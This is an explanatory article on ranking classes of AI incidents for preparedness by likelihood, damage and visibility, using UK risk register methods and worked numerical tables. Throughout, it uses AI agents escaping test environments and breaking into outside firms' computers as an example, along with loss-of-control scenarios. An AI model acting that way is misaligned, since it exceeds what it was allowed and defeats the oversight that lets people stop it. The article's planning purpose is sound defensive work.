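# Ranking classes of AI incidents by likelihood, damage and visibility for preparedness

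## What a preparedness ranking is for

A preparedness ranking lists possible kinds of AI incident in the order a planning team should prepare for them. Governments, AI laboratories and research groups need one because plans take work. A useful plan specifies who can shut a system down, whom to call, what to tell the public and how to restore service, and the people who would carry it out need to practise it. A small team might manage that for three or four kinds of incident a year, but there are dozens of candidates. For example, a foreign state could steal a powerful model, a chatbot could coach someone through making a pathogen, a faulty update could scramble the software that sorts emergency patients, or an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through tools such as a web browser) could break into computers without authorisation. Without a method for choosing among them, a team will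 probably plan for whichever kind was in the news most recently.

### The terms

Each entry in the ranking is an incident class, a group of possible events similar enough to share a cause, unfold in the same way and need the same response. "An AI agent escapes a test and attacks outside computers", as happened to several organisations in 2026, is a usable class because much the same people would take much the same steps whichever laboratory ran the test. "AI cyber incidents" is too broad because it would group the escaped agent with a criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails, and a plan for one is little help with the other.

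In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) define an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, and near misses count as hazards. For example, an agent finding a hole in its test environment is a hazard if an engineer closes the hole in time, but an incident if the agent gets through and wipes a company's database. Among more severe events, a serious incident involves, for instance, a death, and a disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope on its own. Perset and Aranda also allow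 for small incidents that add up to a serious one. These are hard to plan for because there may be no single event that prompts anyone to use the plan.

In a preparedness ranking, the likelihood of an incident class is the probability that at least one incident of that class, above a stated level of damage, occurs within a stated period. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, which is broad enough for every industry but too vague for ranking. If two experts both answer "10%" without naming the period and the damage threshold, they can disagree widely without knowing it. For example, an expert might give a 10% chance, each year, of an agent break-in that costs its victims more than $10 million. Over five years, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if the yearly chance holds steady and the years are independent. If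 the threshold drops to $10,000, the same expert might say 95% for a single year.

Estimates of likelihood usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a kind have occurred per unit of time or use. Suppose agents broke into outside systems four times last year during two million long tasks. The base rate is four a year, or two per million tasks. If use stays flat, both figures give the same forecast. If use grows tenfold and the rate per task holds, the yearly figure still gives four break-ins, while the per-task figure gives forty. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the US standards agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, directs organisations to document likelihood and magnitude using data such as past uses of AI in similar contexts and public incident reports.

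Damage is the harm an event does, measured in deaths, in money, or on a stated scale where counting is hard. A team can estimate the damage from a day's outage at a payment network in money, but for a wave of forged videos in the last week of an election, it has to write down a scale before anyone scores the event. That scale might run from local confusion to an annulled result.

Visibility covers whether anyone detects the event, whether anyone traces it to an AI system, and whether it draws public attention. An event can easily rate high on one of these and low on another. A forged video of a minister may reach millions of people within hours. A lending model that gives one group slightly worse terms may run for years undetected. An agent's break-in may show up in the victim's logs on the first day but be mistaken for a human hacker's work, in which case nobody calls the laboratory that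 could switch the agent off.

The evidence often will not support a strict order, so planners group the classes they cannot order into a tier and treat them as equal. If experts put the likelihood of model theft at 2% to 20% and of agent break-ins at 5% to 30%, and the damage estimates overlap as much, the two classes belong in one tier.

### Why the order differs from an order for prevention

Preparedness means arrangements made beforehand to detect, contain and recover from an incident, whereas prevention means stopping the incident from happening. In the official terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the entry *Prevention* (2017) gives dams that eliminate flood risk and immunisation against disease as examples, while the entry *Preparedness* (2017) lists contingency planning, stockpiles, arrangements for coordination and public information, and field exercises.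 For AI, a test environment that an agent cannot leave is prevention, and a rehearsed procedure for cancelling the agent's passwords within ten minutes is preparedness. Risk managers make the same distinction. ISO lists changing the likelihood and changing the consequences as separate ways to treat a risk, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends the "bow tie", a diagram of a risk's causes and consequences that marks preventive and reactive controls separately.

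*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "preparedness" more broadly, to include efforts to predict, detect or prevent emergencies. That is reasonable for a review of everything a government might do. It is less helpful to a team choosing which plan to write, because the class of incident that most deserves a plan may be one that is hard to prevent.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this happens. In it, *p* is the likelihood of an event in the coming year and *D* is the damage it would do. The example assumes at most one event per class, so expected damage is *p* × *D*. A prevention programme lowers *p* by a fraction *a*, which reduces expected damage by *a* × *p* × *D*. A rehearsed plan lowers *D* by a fraction *b*, which reduces it by *b* × *p* × *D*. All programmes and plans are assumed to cost the same. The model weights in the last row are the numbers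 that make up the trained system, and anyone who copies them can run it.

| Incident class | *p* | *D* | Expected damage | *a* | Prevention saves | *b* | A plan saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into outside firms | 30% | $100m | $30m | 10% | $3m | 60% | $18m |
| Faulty update to hospital software | 20% | $200m | $40m | 70% | $28m | 20% | $8m |
| Theft of a model's weights | 5% | $1,000m | $50m | 40% | $20m | 5% | $2.5m |

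Weight theft ranks first by expected damage, and the faulty update ranks first by how much damage prevention would avert. The agent break-in ranks last on both measures, but it ranks first by a wide margin on how much damage a plan would avert, because it is hard to prevent and easy to contain. Weight theft ranks last on that measure because nobody can recall a copied file. It still belongs near the top of the prevention list, which somebody also has to maintain.

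A team cannot rank incident classes for preparedness by likelihood and damage alone. It also has to ask how much difference a plan would make. This fits NIST's framework, in which organisations prioritise the treatment of risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods".

The fraction *b* is probably the least certain number in the table, and it depends heavily on timing. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Their RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warns that containment may not work if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Visibility therefore affects the savings too. If the chance that someone notices the break-in soon enough to use the plan is only 40%, the plan saves $7.2 million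 instead of $18 million, and it ranks just below a plan for the faulty update, which staff would notice at once.

Prevention and preparedness also affect each other's value. Suppose the hospital supplier adopts the prevention programme and the likelihood of a faulty update falls from 20% to 6%. The plan for that class then saves $2.4 million instead of $8 million. A preparedness ranking therefore needs redoing when prevention changes. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, treat prevention, response and resilience as successive layers of defence. If the chances of a threat getting past each layer multiply, as the reference entry *Defense in depth* explains, then halving any one of them halves the total risk. On that model, whether to put prevention or response first depends on the proportional improvement that the next unit of money buys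 in each.

### Who ranks, and why

Governments rank hazards of all kinds in national risk registers, such as the UK National Risk Register. Expert panels score lists of risks, and in one recent case 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. Research groups tend to pick a few scenarios and study them closely. Wasil and colleagues took three (loss of control over an AI system, theft of model weights by a foreign actor, and use of a public model to develop biological weapons) and asked how well the US government could detect and respond to each. They chose scenarios they considered plausible and said they were not arguing for exact likelihoods. This is a sensible way to find gaps, and they found a large one in the US National Preparedness Report, which did not cover AI-related risk at the time. But plausibility alone is not enough to decide which of the three scenarios to plan for first. Somani and colleagues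 studied loss of control in more depth and found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI laboratories use risk matrices, which place each risk by its likelihood and consequences, to compare risks and set priorities. General standards also support ranking. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) argues that organisations cannot eliminate every incident and failure, and that those that expect to will allocate scarce resources badly. The risks that an organisation judges highest should get the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. ISO tells organisations to set their criteria at the start, compare each analysed risk with them, and then write a treatment plan that states the order of work.

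Neither document provides a ranking. ISO leaves each organisation to decide how to determine the level of a risk, and NIST does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. NIST is revising its framework, and ISO, which confirmed its standard in 2023, now marks it for revision. A more basic limit is that NIST writes for organisations that build or use AI systems. It advises them to stop development and deployment safely when a risk is unacceptable, until the risk is manageable. A health ministry cannot stop another organisation's model, so it has more need of a plan.

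NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low. This matters to any team that ranks incident classes, because classes without data tend to end up at the bottom of the list.

The methods used to rank AI incidents predate the study of those incidents. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the Delphi method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict. In an early exercise, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) later described the technique in print. Experts answer separately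 and give reasons, an organiser circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise, typically over two to four rounds. Horizon scanning, a structured search for early signs of developments that may matter later, came from foresight work in government and science policy, and its organisers often finish with a round of expert scoring much like Delphi. Engineering risk analysis grew up in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where analysts trace how component failures combine into an accident. Koessler and Schuett doubt that its fault trees and event trees are enough by themselves for catastrophic AI risks, which also have economic, political and social causes.

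### The steps, and two questions for the result

Ranking follows a fixed sequence of steps, which teams usually repeat more than once. The team first lists the incident classes and defines their boundaries. It estimates how likely and how damaging each class is, then judges whether anyone would notice an event, trace it to an AI system and act. It combines these judgements into a ranked list or a set of tiers, checks the result, and uses it to decide on plans, equipment and exercises.

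Readers of a preparedness ranking should check both its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well it separates classes that really differ, and calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster can have either without the other. Suppose that two of twenty incident classes produce an event within the year. A forecaster who gave every class a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast would not help a planner tell the classes apart. A forecaster who gave 90% to the two that occurred and 60% to each of the other eighteen would have the order right but be poorly calibrated, because those probabilities add up to 12.6 expected events when only two occurred.

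A team can make a first check on separation once the scores are in, by comparing the gaps between the classes' scores with the disagreement among scorers. Checking calibration takes longer because the team has to wait for incidents to happen, and there may never be enough incidents in the rarest and worst classes to check it.

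## Finding the incident classes and drawing their boundaries

If a team leaves an incident class off the list, it won't rank that class and probably won't plan for it. The team can also enter "AI-assisted cyberattack" as one class or split it into ten, and that choice alone can decide whether such attacks rank near the top.

Koessler and Schuett recommend finding candidate classes with scenario analysis, which looks forward from a development, and the fishbone method, which works back from a bad outcome. In scenario analysis, a team might suppose that companies let AI agents make payments without approval, and ask what could go wrong. With the fishbone method, it might start from a hospital losing its patient records and repeatedly ask "why?" to find possible causes. They recommend risk taxonomies even more strongly, because a team can use an existing one to find risks it has overlooked.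 A small team using these methods will still mostly find risks its own members know about, which is a good reason to ask more people.

### A horizon scan, step by step

A yearly exercise in conservation biology shows how to ask more people and still end up with a manageable list. William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues have used horizon scanning since 2009 to look for developments that could affect wildlife. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes how a panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers cut 96 candidates to 15.

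To begin the scan, each panel member submitted two to five candidate issues, drawn from their own research or from asking others. Together they consulted about 700 people. The organisers removed six issues about funding shifts that were already under way and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, which left 88 issues.

Each member then scored all 88 issues independently and confidentially, giving each a single number from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. People tire towards the end of a long list, so the organisers randomly gave each member one of three differently ordered versions. They then converted the scores to ranks.

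Before the discussion, the organisers merged another pair of similar issues and replaced two more, one because it raised ethical concerns and the other because an earlier scan had covered it. They also flagged three issues as too familiar because more than 55% of the panel had heard of each. Members could argue for keeping a familiar issue or restoring one that had ranked low. The panel kept one issue this way, and thirty-five went forward.

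Each member studied four or five issues that someone else had submitted, and the panel met in September 2025 to discuss all 35. Members scored each issue again right after discussing it, and the 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list. Face-to-face discussion is less anonymous than a pure Delphi exercise, so a persuasive speaker may sway the other members, but a specialist can also correct a misunderstanding that the other 25 people share.

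Ranks put members on the same footing even if one scores everything between 600 and 900 while another stays below 300. Taking the median rank limits the effect of a single dissenter. Suppose five people rank one issue 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60, and another 8, 9, 9, 10 and 11. The first issue has the better median (4 against 9) but the worse mean (14.8 against 9.4). The median also limits the effect of one person who knows something the others do not, so the right to rescue a low-ranked issue is worth copying.

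The method needs one change for AI incidents, because Sutherland's panel looks for issues that are novel and little known. It would probably reject an AI agent escaping a test and attacking outside computers, since that has already happened and most specialists have heard of it. A preparedness team needs that class on its list, so it could drop novelty as a criterion or use the scan only to add to a list of familiar classes. At a minute per item, scoring sixty candidates takes each scorer an hour.

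Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes the aim of horizon scanning as better preparedness rather than accuracy. That is a fair reason to list events that may never happen, but each entry still has to be specific enough to prepare for. The conservation panel's 2016 list included "artificial superintelligence". Looking back ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues discuss software that identifies species and the worry that conservation money will go to large organisations that can do research remotely. Nobody could write a plan for a heading so broad that it covers almost anything that happens in AI.

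### Using AI agents to widen the list

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help with the search. The study used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants write a development at the centre of a page, ask what happens next, and then ask the same question about each answer. Three rounds are usually enough to identify the main knock-on effects.

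The researchers applied it to four uses of AI, from the ordinary to the speculative: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. For each use, they ran the wheel 30 times with six agents. Each agent was a copy of the language model GPT-4.1 mini with an assigned attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic", and could not take actions. The attitudes mattered because in a pilot without them, more than 90% of the final-round consequences were risks rather than benefits. Each agent worked through three rounds without seeing the others' answers, then sorted its own results into risks and benefits. Another model removed duplicates.

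A run produced on average 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the use, which amounted to 27 to 47 separate risks. For comparison, the researchers had 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople do the same exercise, some of them with an AI assistant. The experts listed 7 to 17 risks per use without the assistant and 23 to 32 with it. Laypeople without the assistant listed 14 to 20.

A panel of 170 experts then rated the agents' risks, and another 120 rated the human ones, without knowing where either set came from. They judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. For people working alone, the share was usually between 12% and 43%. The experts found the human risks less novel, but more likely and more severe. Some of the gap in systemic risks is probably because the agents' prompts asked for systemic consequences and defined the term.

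Seven senior specialists also reviewed the agents' output for the three less established uses. They set aside some risks as too vague or too generic (data breaches can happen with any AI system) and added 19 that the agents had missed. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse without the school or the police ever hearing of it. That is much closer to something a planner could use than most of the agents' entries, which tend to read like "trust in educational institutions collapses widely".

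The count also overstates the number of separate risks. The published list for the toy has 27 entries, and three of them describe children failing to learn critical thinking. In one run that the researchers checked, the duplicate remover only cut 27 risks to 25. A team that used such a list unedited would rank the same risk three times.

Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should supply a wide range of ideas and people should judge them. The results support that division for brainstorming but are less informative about emergencies. The study covered the effects of widespread use, most of which would build up over years, and the raters judged likelihood on a five-point scale with no stated period. A team that wanted incidents would have to ask the agents for events that start on a particular day, then check the output for repeats by hand.

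### How the UK register chooses and describes its risks

The UK government faces the same problem across every kind of hazard. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register*, the public version of a classified assessment, includes only risks that would have a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Departments propose and own the risks, and outside experts challenge the assessments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 edition, the government aims for a representative set of risks rather than a complete list, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share.

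Each entry in the UK's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors discard highly unlikely variations. For example, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) describes a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, and a river flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

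The same approach works for the escaped agent. In a mild version, the agent reaches one outside server and the laboratory stops it within the hour. In an extreme version, copies of it run on machines around the world and nobody can remove them. In a reasonable worst case, it might break into forty firms over a weekend and cause ten of them to lose a week's service. The team then has to estimate the likelihood of that scenario. The chance of any break-in might be 30% while the chance of the forty-firm version is 3%, and a team that combines the 30% figure with the forty-firm damage will rank the class far too high.

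The register scores likelihood from 1 to 5. The bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, so each boundary is about five times the one before. Impact also gets a score from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. (Grids of this sort have faults of their own, which affect how a team should combine the scores.)

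Likelihood is assessed over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts, because threats from people change faster. The choice of period can change the score of an incident near the edge of a band. An attack with a 12% chance over two years scores 4. If the rate holds and the periods are independent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.88^2.5, or about 27%, which scores 5. Some AI incidents could fit either category. If an escaped agent breaks into a firm, the laboratory might call it an accident, while the firm would call it an attack. A team ranking AI incidents should probably use one period for everything.

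### Where the register puts AI

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, weaken a country over years and are assessed separately. In 2023 the Cabinet Office said that AI had both acute and chronic implications. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including the impacts of AI's use and capability.

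In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not promise to add them. He replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

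The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July. It has 95 entries, up from the 89 that BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) counted in the previous edition. Defence Online (2026) reports that seven of the risks are new, including a cyberattack on water infrastructure, interference in democracy, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024. None of the additions described in the government's guide is itself an AI incident. The guide again treats AI as a chronic risk, and requires the department responsible for each acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. Its main example is cyberattacks, which AI can speed up and make possible for less skilled attackers.

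This treatment is reasonable because people need tankers and bottled water when an attack shuts down a water company, whether or not the attacker used AI. Adding "AI-assisted attack on water infrastructure" as a separate entry would duplicate an existing plan. It would also be hard to score, since AI will soon play some part in most serious cyberattacks, if it does not already.

The treatment works less well when responders have to stop the AI system itself. A plan for a water outage will not list who at a laboratory can shut an agent down or how to reach that person at night. Keeping loss of control in a separate register also makes it harder to compare with a pandemic or a power cut, and Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact scores for those scenarios. A reasonable compromise would be to treat AI as an aggravating factor where the existing plan would work unchanged, and to create an AI class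 where the response needs steps that no existing plan contains.

### Four ways to divide the same incidents

Once a team has its candidates, it can sort them into classes by cause, harm, sector or the response they need. The table sorts five invented incidents in each of these four ways.

| Incident | Cause | Main harm | Sector | First steps in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test and breaks into a hospital's network | Accident | Delayed treatment | Health | The laboratory stops the agent; the hospital works on paper |
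| Criminals use their own copy of a model to break into a hospital's network | Misuse | Delayed treatment | Health | The hospital isolates its network and works on paper; police look for the criminals |
| A faulty update scrambles the software that sorts emergency patients | Accident | Delayed treatment | Health | The supplier restores the old version; staff sort patients by hand |
| A faulty update makes a bank's AI system block payments | Accident | Lost money | Finance | The supplier restores the old version; staff approve payments by hand |
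| A chatbot coaches someone through making a pathogen | Misuse | Deaths | Health | Health officials contain the outbreak; the chatbot's provider gives its records to the police |

Koessler and Schuett use a common division by cause: misuse (somebody intends harm), accidents (nobody does) and structural risks, which come from economic, political and social forces. Competition that pushes laboratories to cut corners on safety is a structural risk. Causes are useful for prevention and for estimating likelihood, because theft and faulty updates become more common for different reasons. They are less useful during a response, because the hospital in the top two rows cannot tell on the first morning whether it is dealing with an accident or a crime. Most structural risks have no clear starting point, so they belong with the chronic ones.

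Dividing incidents by harm puts the top three rows together, which makes damage easier to estimate because all three use the same scale, but it doesn't help the planner much in deciding what to do. Dividing by sector suits regulators and ministries, who already have contacts and emergency arrangements in their own field. But many sectors use the same few models, so a flaw in one model may be listed as separate health, finance and transport incidents that each look minor.

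Large taxonomies often mix these principles. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has sorted 1,725 risks from published frameworks into 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and another covers the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm. The chatbot that helps with a pathogen could go in either, because the first is defined by what the system can do and the second by how somebody uses it.

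This overlap is harmless in a library of risks, where a reader can look in both places, but it causes two errors in a ranking. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at 4%. If each counts it under both headings, the list contains the same 4% twice. If one counts it only under capabilities and the other only under weapons, they will appear to disagree about both classes, although they gave the attack the same chance.

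Requiring every class to be an event removes most of the overlap. A model that could help make a weapon is a hazard rather than an event, so the team takes "dangerous capabilities" off the list and uses it as evidence about the likelihood of several of the remaining classes. The MIT taxonomy is still a good checklist, since a team can go through its 24 subdomains and look for events missing from its own list.

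### Should a shared response define the class?

Grouping incidents by the response they need is attractive for a preparedness ranking because the team is choosing which plans to write, so each class should correspond to one plan. In the table, the two faulty updates involve different sectors and different harms, but a single procedure for restoring an old version would serve both. Responders can also usually see what they need to do before they know the cause. The Cabinet Office uses similar logic to split risks in the register, adding a separate scenario if the impact or the planning required would be substantially different. This is why coastal, river and surface-water flooding have separate entries.

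The strongest objection to grouping incidents by the response they need is that it makes likelihood hard to estimate. Nobody keeps statistics on "incidents that call for restoring an old version", because records and expertise tend to be organized by cause, harm or sector. An engineer can estimate how often updates fail, and a security specialist can estimate how often somebody tampers with one, but neither can say much about a class that contains both.

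The right response also depends on who is planning. The hospital can treat the top two rows of the table as nearly the same incident, because in both cases it disconnects computers and switches to paper forms. The laboratory has to treat them as completely different, because it can stop its own agent but can do nothing about a copy that criminals run on their own machines. If a ministry and a laboratory both build classes around responses, their lists will therefore be hard to compare.

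The team also risks including only incidents it already knows how to handle. If the team defines each class by its response, an incident that nobody knows how to respond to won't fit into any class. Loss of control is the clearest example, since Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold even for declaring such an emergency.

These objections are serious, but a team can meet most of them by keeping two levels of classes. The lower level contains subclasses that each have a single cause, and experts estimate the likelihood and damage of each subclass. The upper level groups the subclasses that one plan would serve, and the team ranks those groups. Incidents with no known response get their own group, where the first task is to work out what a response would involve. To decide whether two subclasses belong together, the team can draft a plan for one and count how many steps would still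 work for the other. One plan is enough if eight of ten steps would work for both, but the team needs two plans if the only shared step is calling the press office.

### Lumping and splitting

Even with sensible boundaries, how broadly a class is defined affects its rank. Suppose AI-assisted fraud has ten subclasses, such as cloned voices, fake invoices and forged identity documents, each with a 3% chance of causing a serious incident this year. Listed separately, all ten rank below another class with a 10% chance. If the subclasses are independent, the chance that at least one causes a serious incident is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Merging them into one class therefore moves fraud well above the other class, even though the underlying risks are the same.

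The ten subclasses may not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in one widely used identity check sets off all ten together, and that other causes bring each subclass's total chance to 3%. The chance of at least one incident is then about 19%. If the ten always occurred together, it would be 3%, but they would do far more damage each time. The table scores each case on the UK scale, using its bands for a one-year period.

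| Treatment of the ten subclasses | Likelihood | UK score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | 3% each | 3 |
| One class, independent subclasses | 26% | 5 |
| One class, 1% chance of a shared flaw | 19% | 4 |
| One class, subclasses always occur together | 3% | 3 |
| One class, at the average of its members | 3% | 3 |

The last row reflects what the Cabinet Office did in its 2023 register. To protect sensitive information, it combined some risks into themed groups and placed each group at the average likelihood and impact of its members. The average gives a fair idea of a typical risk in the group but understates the chance that at least one of them will happen. A reader who does not know which convention applies could misread a group by two bands.

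*Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the government added three risks to the 2026 register: cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on policing. The government put all three in the 5–25% likelihood band and rated their impact "moderate". If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, a single entry for all three would have a 27% chance and move into the top band. The government had good reason to list them separately, since restoring a water supply has little in common with recovering police records.

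An incident class that is too broad can also produce vague estimates. For the new entry on a digital outage, Infosecurity Magazine gives a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Some of that range is probably real uncertainty, but when experts give such a wide range, it is worth checking whether they have different events in mind. If they do, splitting the entry would narrow the range.

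The merged figure of 26% is the correct probability of at least one serious AI-assisted fraud this year, if the subclasses are independent. The mistake is to compare a broad class with a narrow one and conclude that the broad one deserves the first plan. Whoever writes the list can skew the ranking this way, deliberately or not. A fraud unit that wants funding has a reason to merge its subclasses, and a company that wants less attention on its agents has a reason to list their break-ins by sector.

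Ranking classes by how much their plans would save, instead of by likelihood, removes most of the advantage of drawing a class broadly. Suppose an incident in any of the ten fraud subclasses, or in the rival class, would cost $100 million, and a plan halves the damage wherever it applies. Assuming at most one incident in each, expected damage is $3 million for each fraud subclass, or $30 million for all ten, and $10 million for the rival. If one fraud plan covers all ten subclasses, it saves $15 million, compared with $5 million for the rival's plan, and fraud should rank higher. If the fraud plan covers only two subclasses, cloned voices and fake invoices, it saves $3 million and the rival should rank higher.

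Teams can also limit the problem by fixing the class boundaries before anyone scores, and by assigning that work to people who will not run the resulting programmes. After scoring, they can merge a few neighbouring classes, split a few large ones and recalculate. If a class ranks near the top under only one set of boundaries, the team should not treat its rank as a finding about risk.

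## Estimating likelihood and damage with few past cases

Once a team has fixed its classes, it should estimate each one's likelihood and damage together, because a likelihood means little without a damage threshold. If a questionnaire puts them in separate columns, an expert can easily rate likelihood with small break-ins in mind and damage with a catastrophe in mind.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from safety engineering in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A class of incidents that covers events of many sizes therefore needs more than one likelihood.

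### The exceedance curve

The team can estimate the probability that damage will exceed each of several thresholds within a year. Plotting these estimates with damage on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis gives an exceedance curve. The curve cannot rise from left to right, because every event that costs more than $100 million also costs more than $10 million. Its steepness matters most because it shows how much less likely large losses are than small ones.

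Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated how quickly cyber incidents that hit several organisations at once become rarer as they get larger. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a shared cause, and found more than 150 events, including four known catastrophes such as the faulty CrowdStrike update. The sizes were consistent with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, here five to seven. Extrapolating from this, they expect a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion about once every 206 years.

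The table applies a sixfold drop to agent break-ins, with invented frequencies.

| Damage from one event | Events a year, this size or larger | Events a year in this band | Typical damage | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m to $10m | 0.6 | 0.5 | $3m | $1.5m |
| $10m to $100m | 0.1 | 0.083 | $30m | $2.5m |
| $100m to $1bn | 0.017 | 0.014 | $300m | $4.2m |
| $1bn to $10bn | 0.0028 | 0.0023 | $3bn | $6.9m |
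| Over $10bn | 0.00046 | 0.00046 | $30bn | $13.9m |

The second column is the exceedance curve, written as a frequency. Yearly frequency and yearly probability are almost the same for rare events, but at 0.6 events a year, the chance of at least one is 45%. Expected damage is $29 million a year. Break-ins that cost at least $1 billion happen about once in 360 years but account for 72% of that damage, while those that cost less than $10 million happen every other year and account for 5%.

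Each band adds more to the total damage than the band below it because its events are ten times larger but only six times rarer. If they were ten times rarer, every band would add the same amount, and if they were twenty times rarer, small events would make up most of the total. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large events stay fairly likely. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes catastrophic risk modelling as the study of such cases, where rare extremes make up most of the total.

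A heavy tail makes it hard to rank classes by expected damage. With a sixfold drop and no upper limit on size, expected damage is infinite, so the team has to choose a limit. The table uses $30 billion, shown in the last row. Raising it to $100 billion increases expected damage from $29 million to $61 million, and the class may move up several places because of a limit that nobody has evidence for.

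The slope is also uncertain. Henderson and colleagues measured size by the number of victims rather than dollars, and used five years of claims to describe an event expected once in two centuries. AI incidents might have a heavier tail than cyber incidents in general. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one model could hit thousands of firms on the same day. They also think the most serious incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

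Mid-sized events may matter more for preparedness than the largest ones. Suppose a plan for agent break-ins prevents 60% of the damage from events below $1 billion but only 5% of the damage from larger ones, which overwhelm it. The plan then saves about $5.9 million a year, and more than 80% of that comes from the smaller events. The team would need a different plan for the largest events and should probably list them as a separate class.

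### Classes with many past cases

For common kinds of incident, a team can start by counting past cases. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of submitted cases, mostly from news reports, that human editors review. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects incidents from news in many languages, found 435 in January 2026 alone. The two sources have different rules for what counts as an incident, so a team should take all its base rates from one of them.

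The count for each class is more useful to a planner than the total, and the two can move differently. MIT uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of risk. Between 2021 and 2025, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose, while the share involving systems that were not capable or robust enough fell. A class's share can fall while its count rises. Recorded failures and safety problems of AI systems rose from 34 in 2023 to 40 in 2024, although their share of the total dropped from 23% to 19%.

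To draw an exceedance curve from the database, the team also needs to know how bad each incident was. In the sorting tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the language model first summarises an incident and lists the harms, then rates each kind of harm in a separate step that leaves out the commentary in the original reports. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

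A tool that rates severity may be accurate enough for the common, mild incidents, but its errors can badly distort the estimate of how common severe ones are. Suppose a class contains 300 mild incidents and three severe ones. If the tool wrongly rates 2% of the mild incidents as severe, it adds six false cases to the three real ones, and the team will think severe incidents are three times as common as they are. Reading every incident the tool rates as severe would fix most of this and take an afternoon.

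### A forecast of recorded incidents

Planning for next year requires an estimate of how many incidents will occur. The winning entry in a forecasting hackathon tried to produce one by fitting a statistical model to the AI Incident Database, using data from 2010 to part of 2025. The model uses Poisson regression, a standard method for counts that treats incidents as random events whose average rate changes over time. It lets the growth rate change in 2021 and gives recent years more weight. A second model divides each year's total among seven kinds of risk, and repeated simulations produce a range of estimates.

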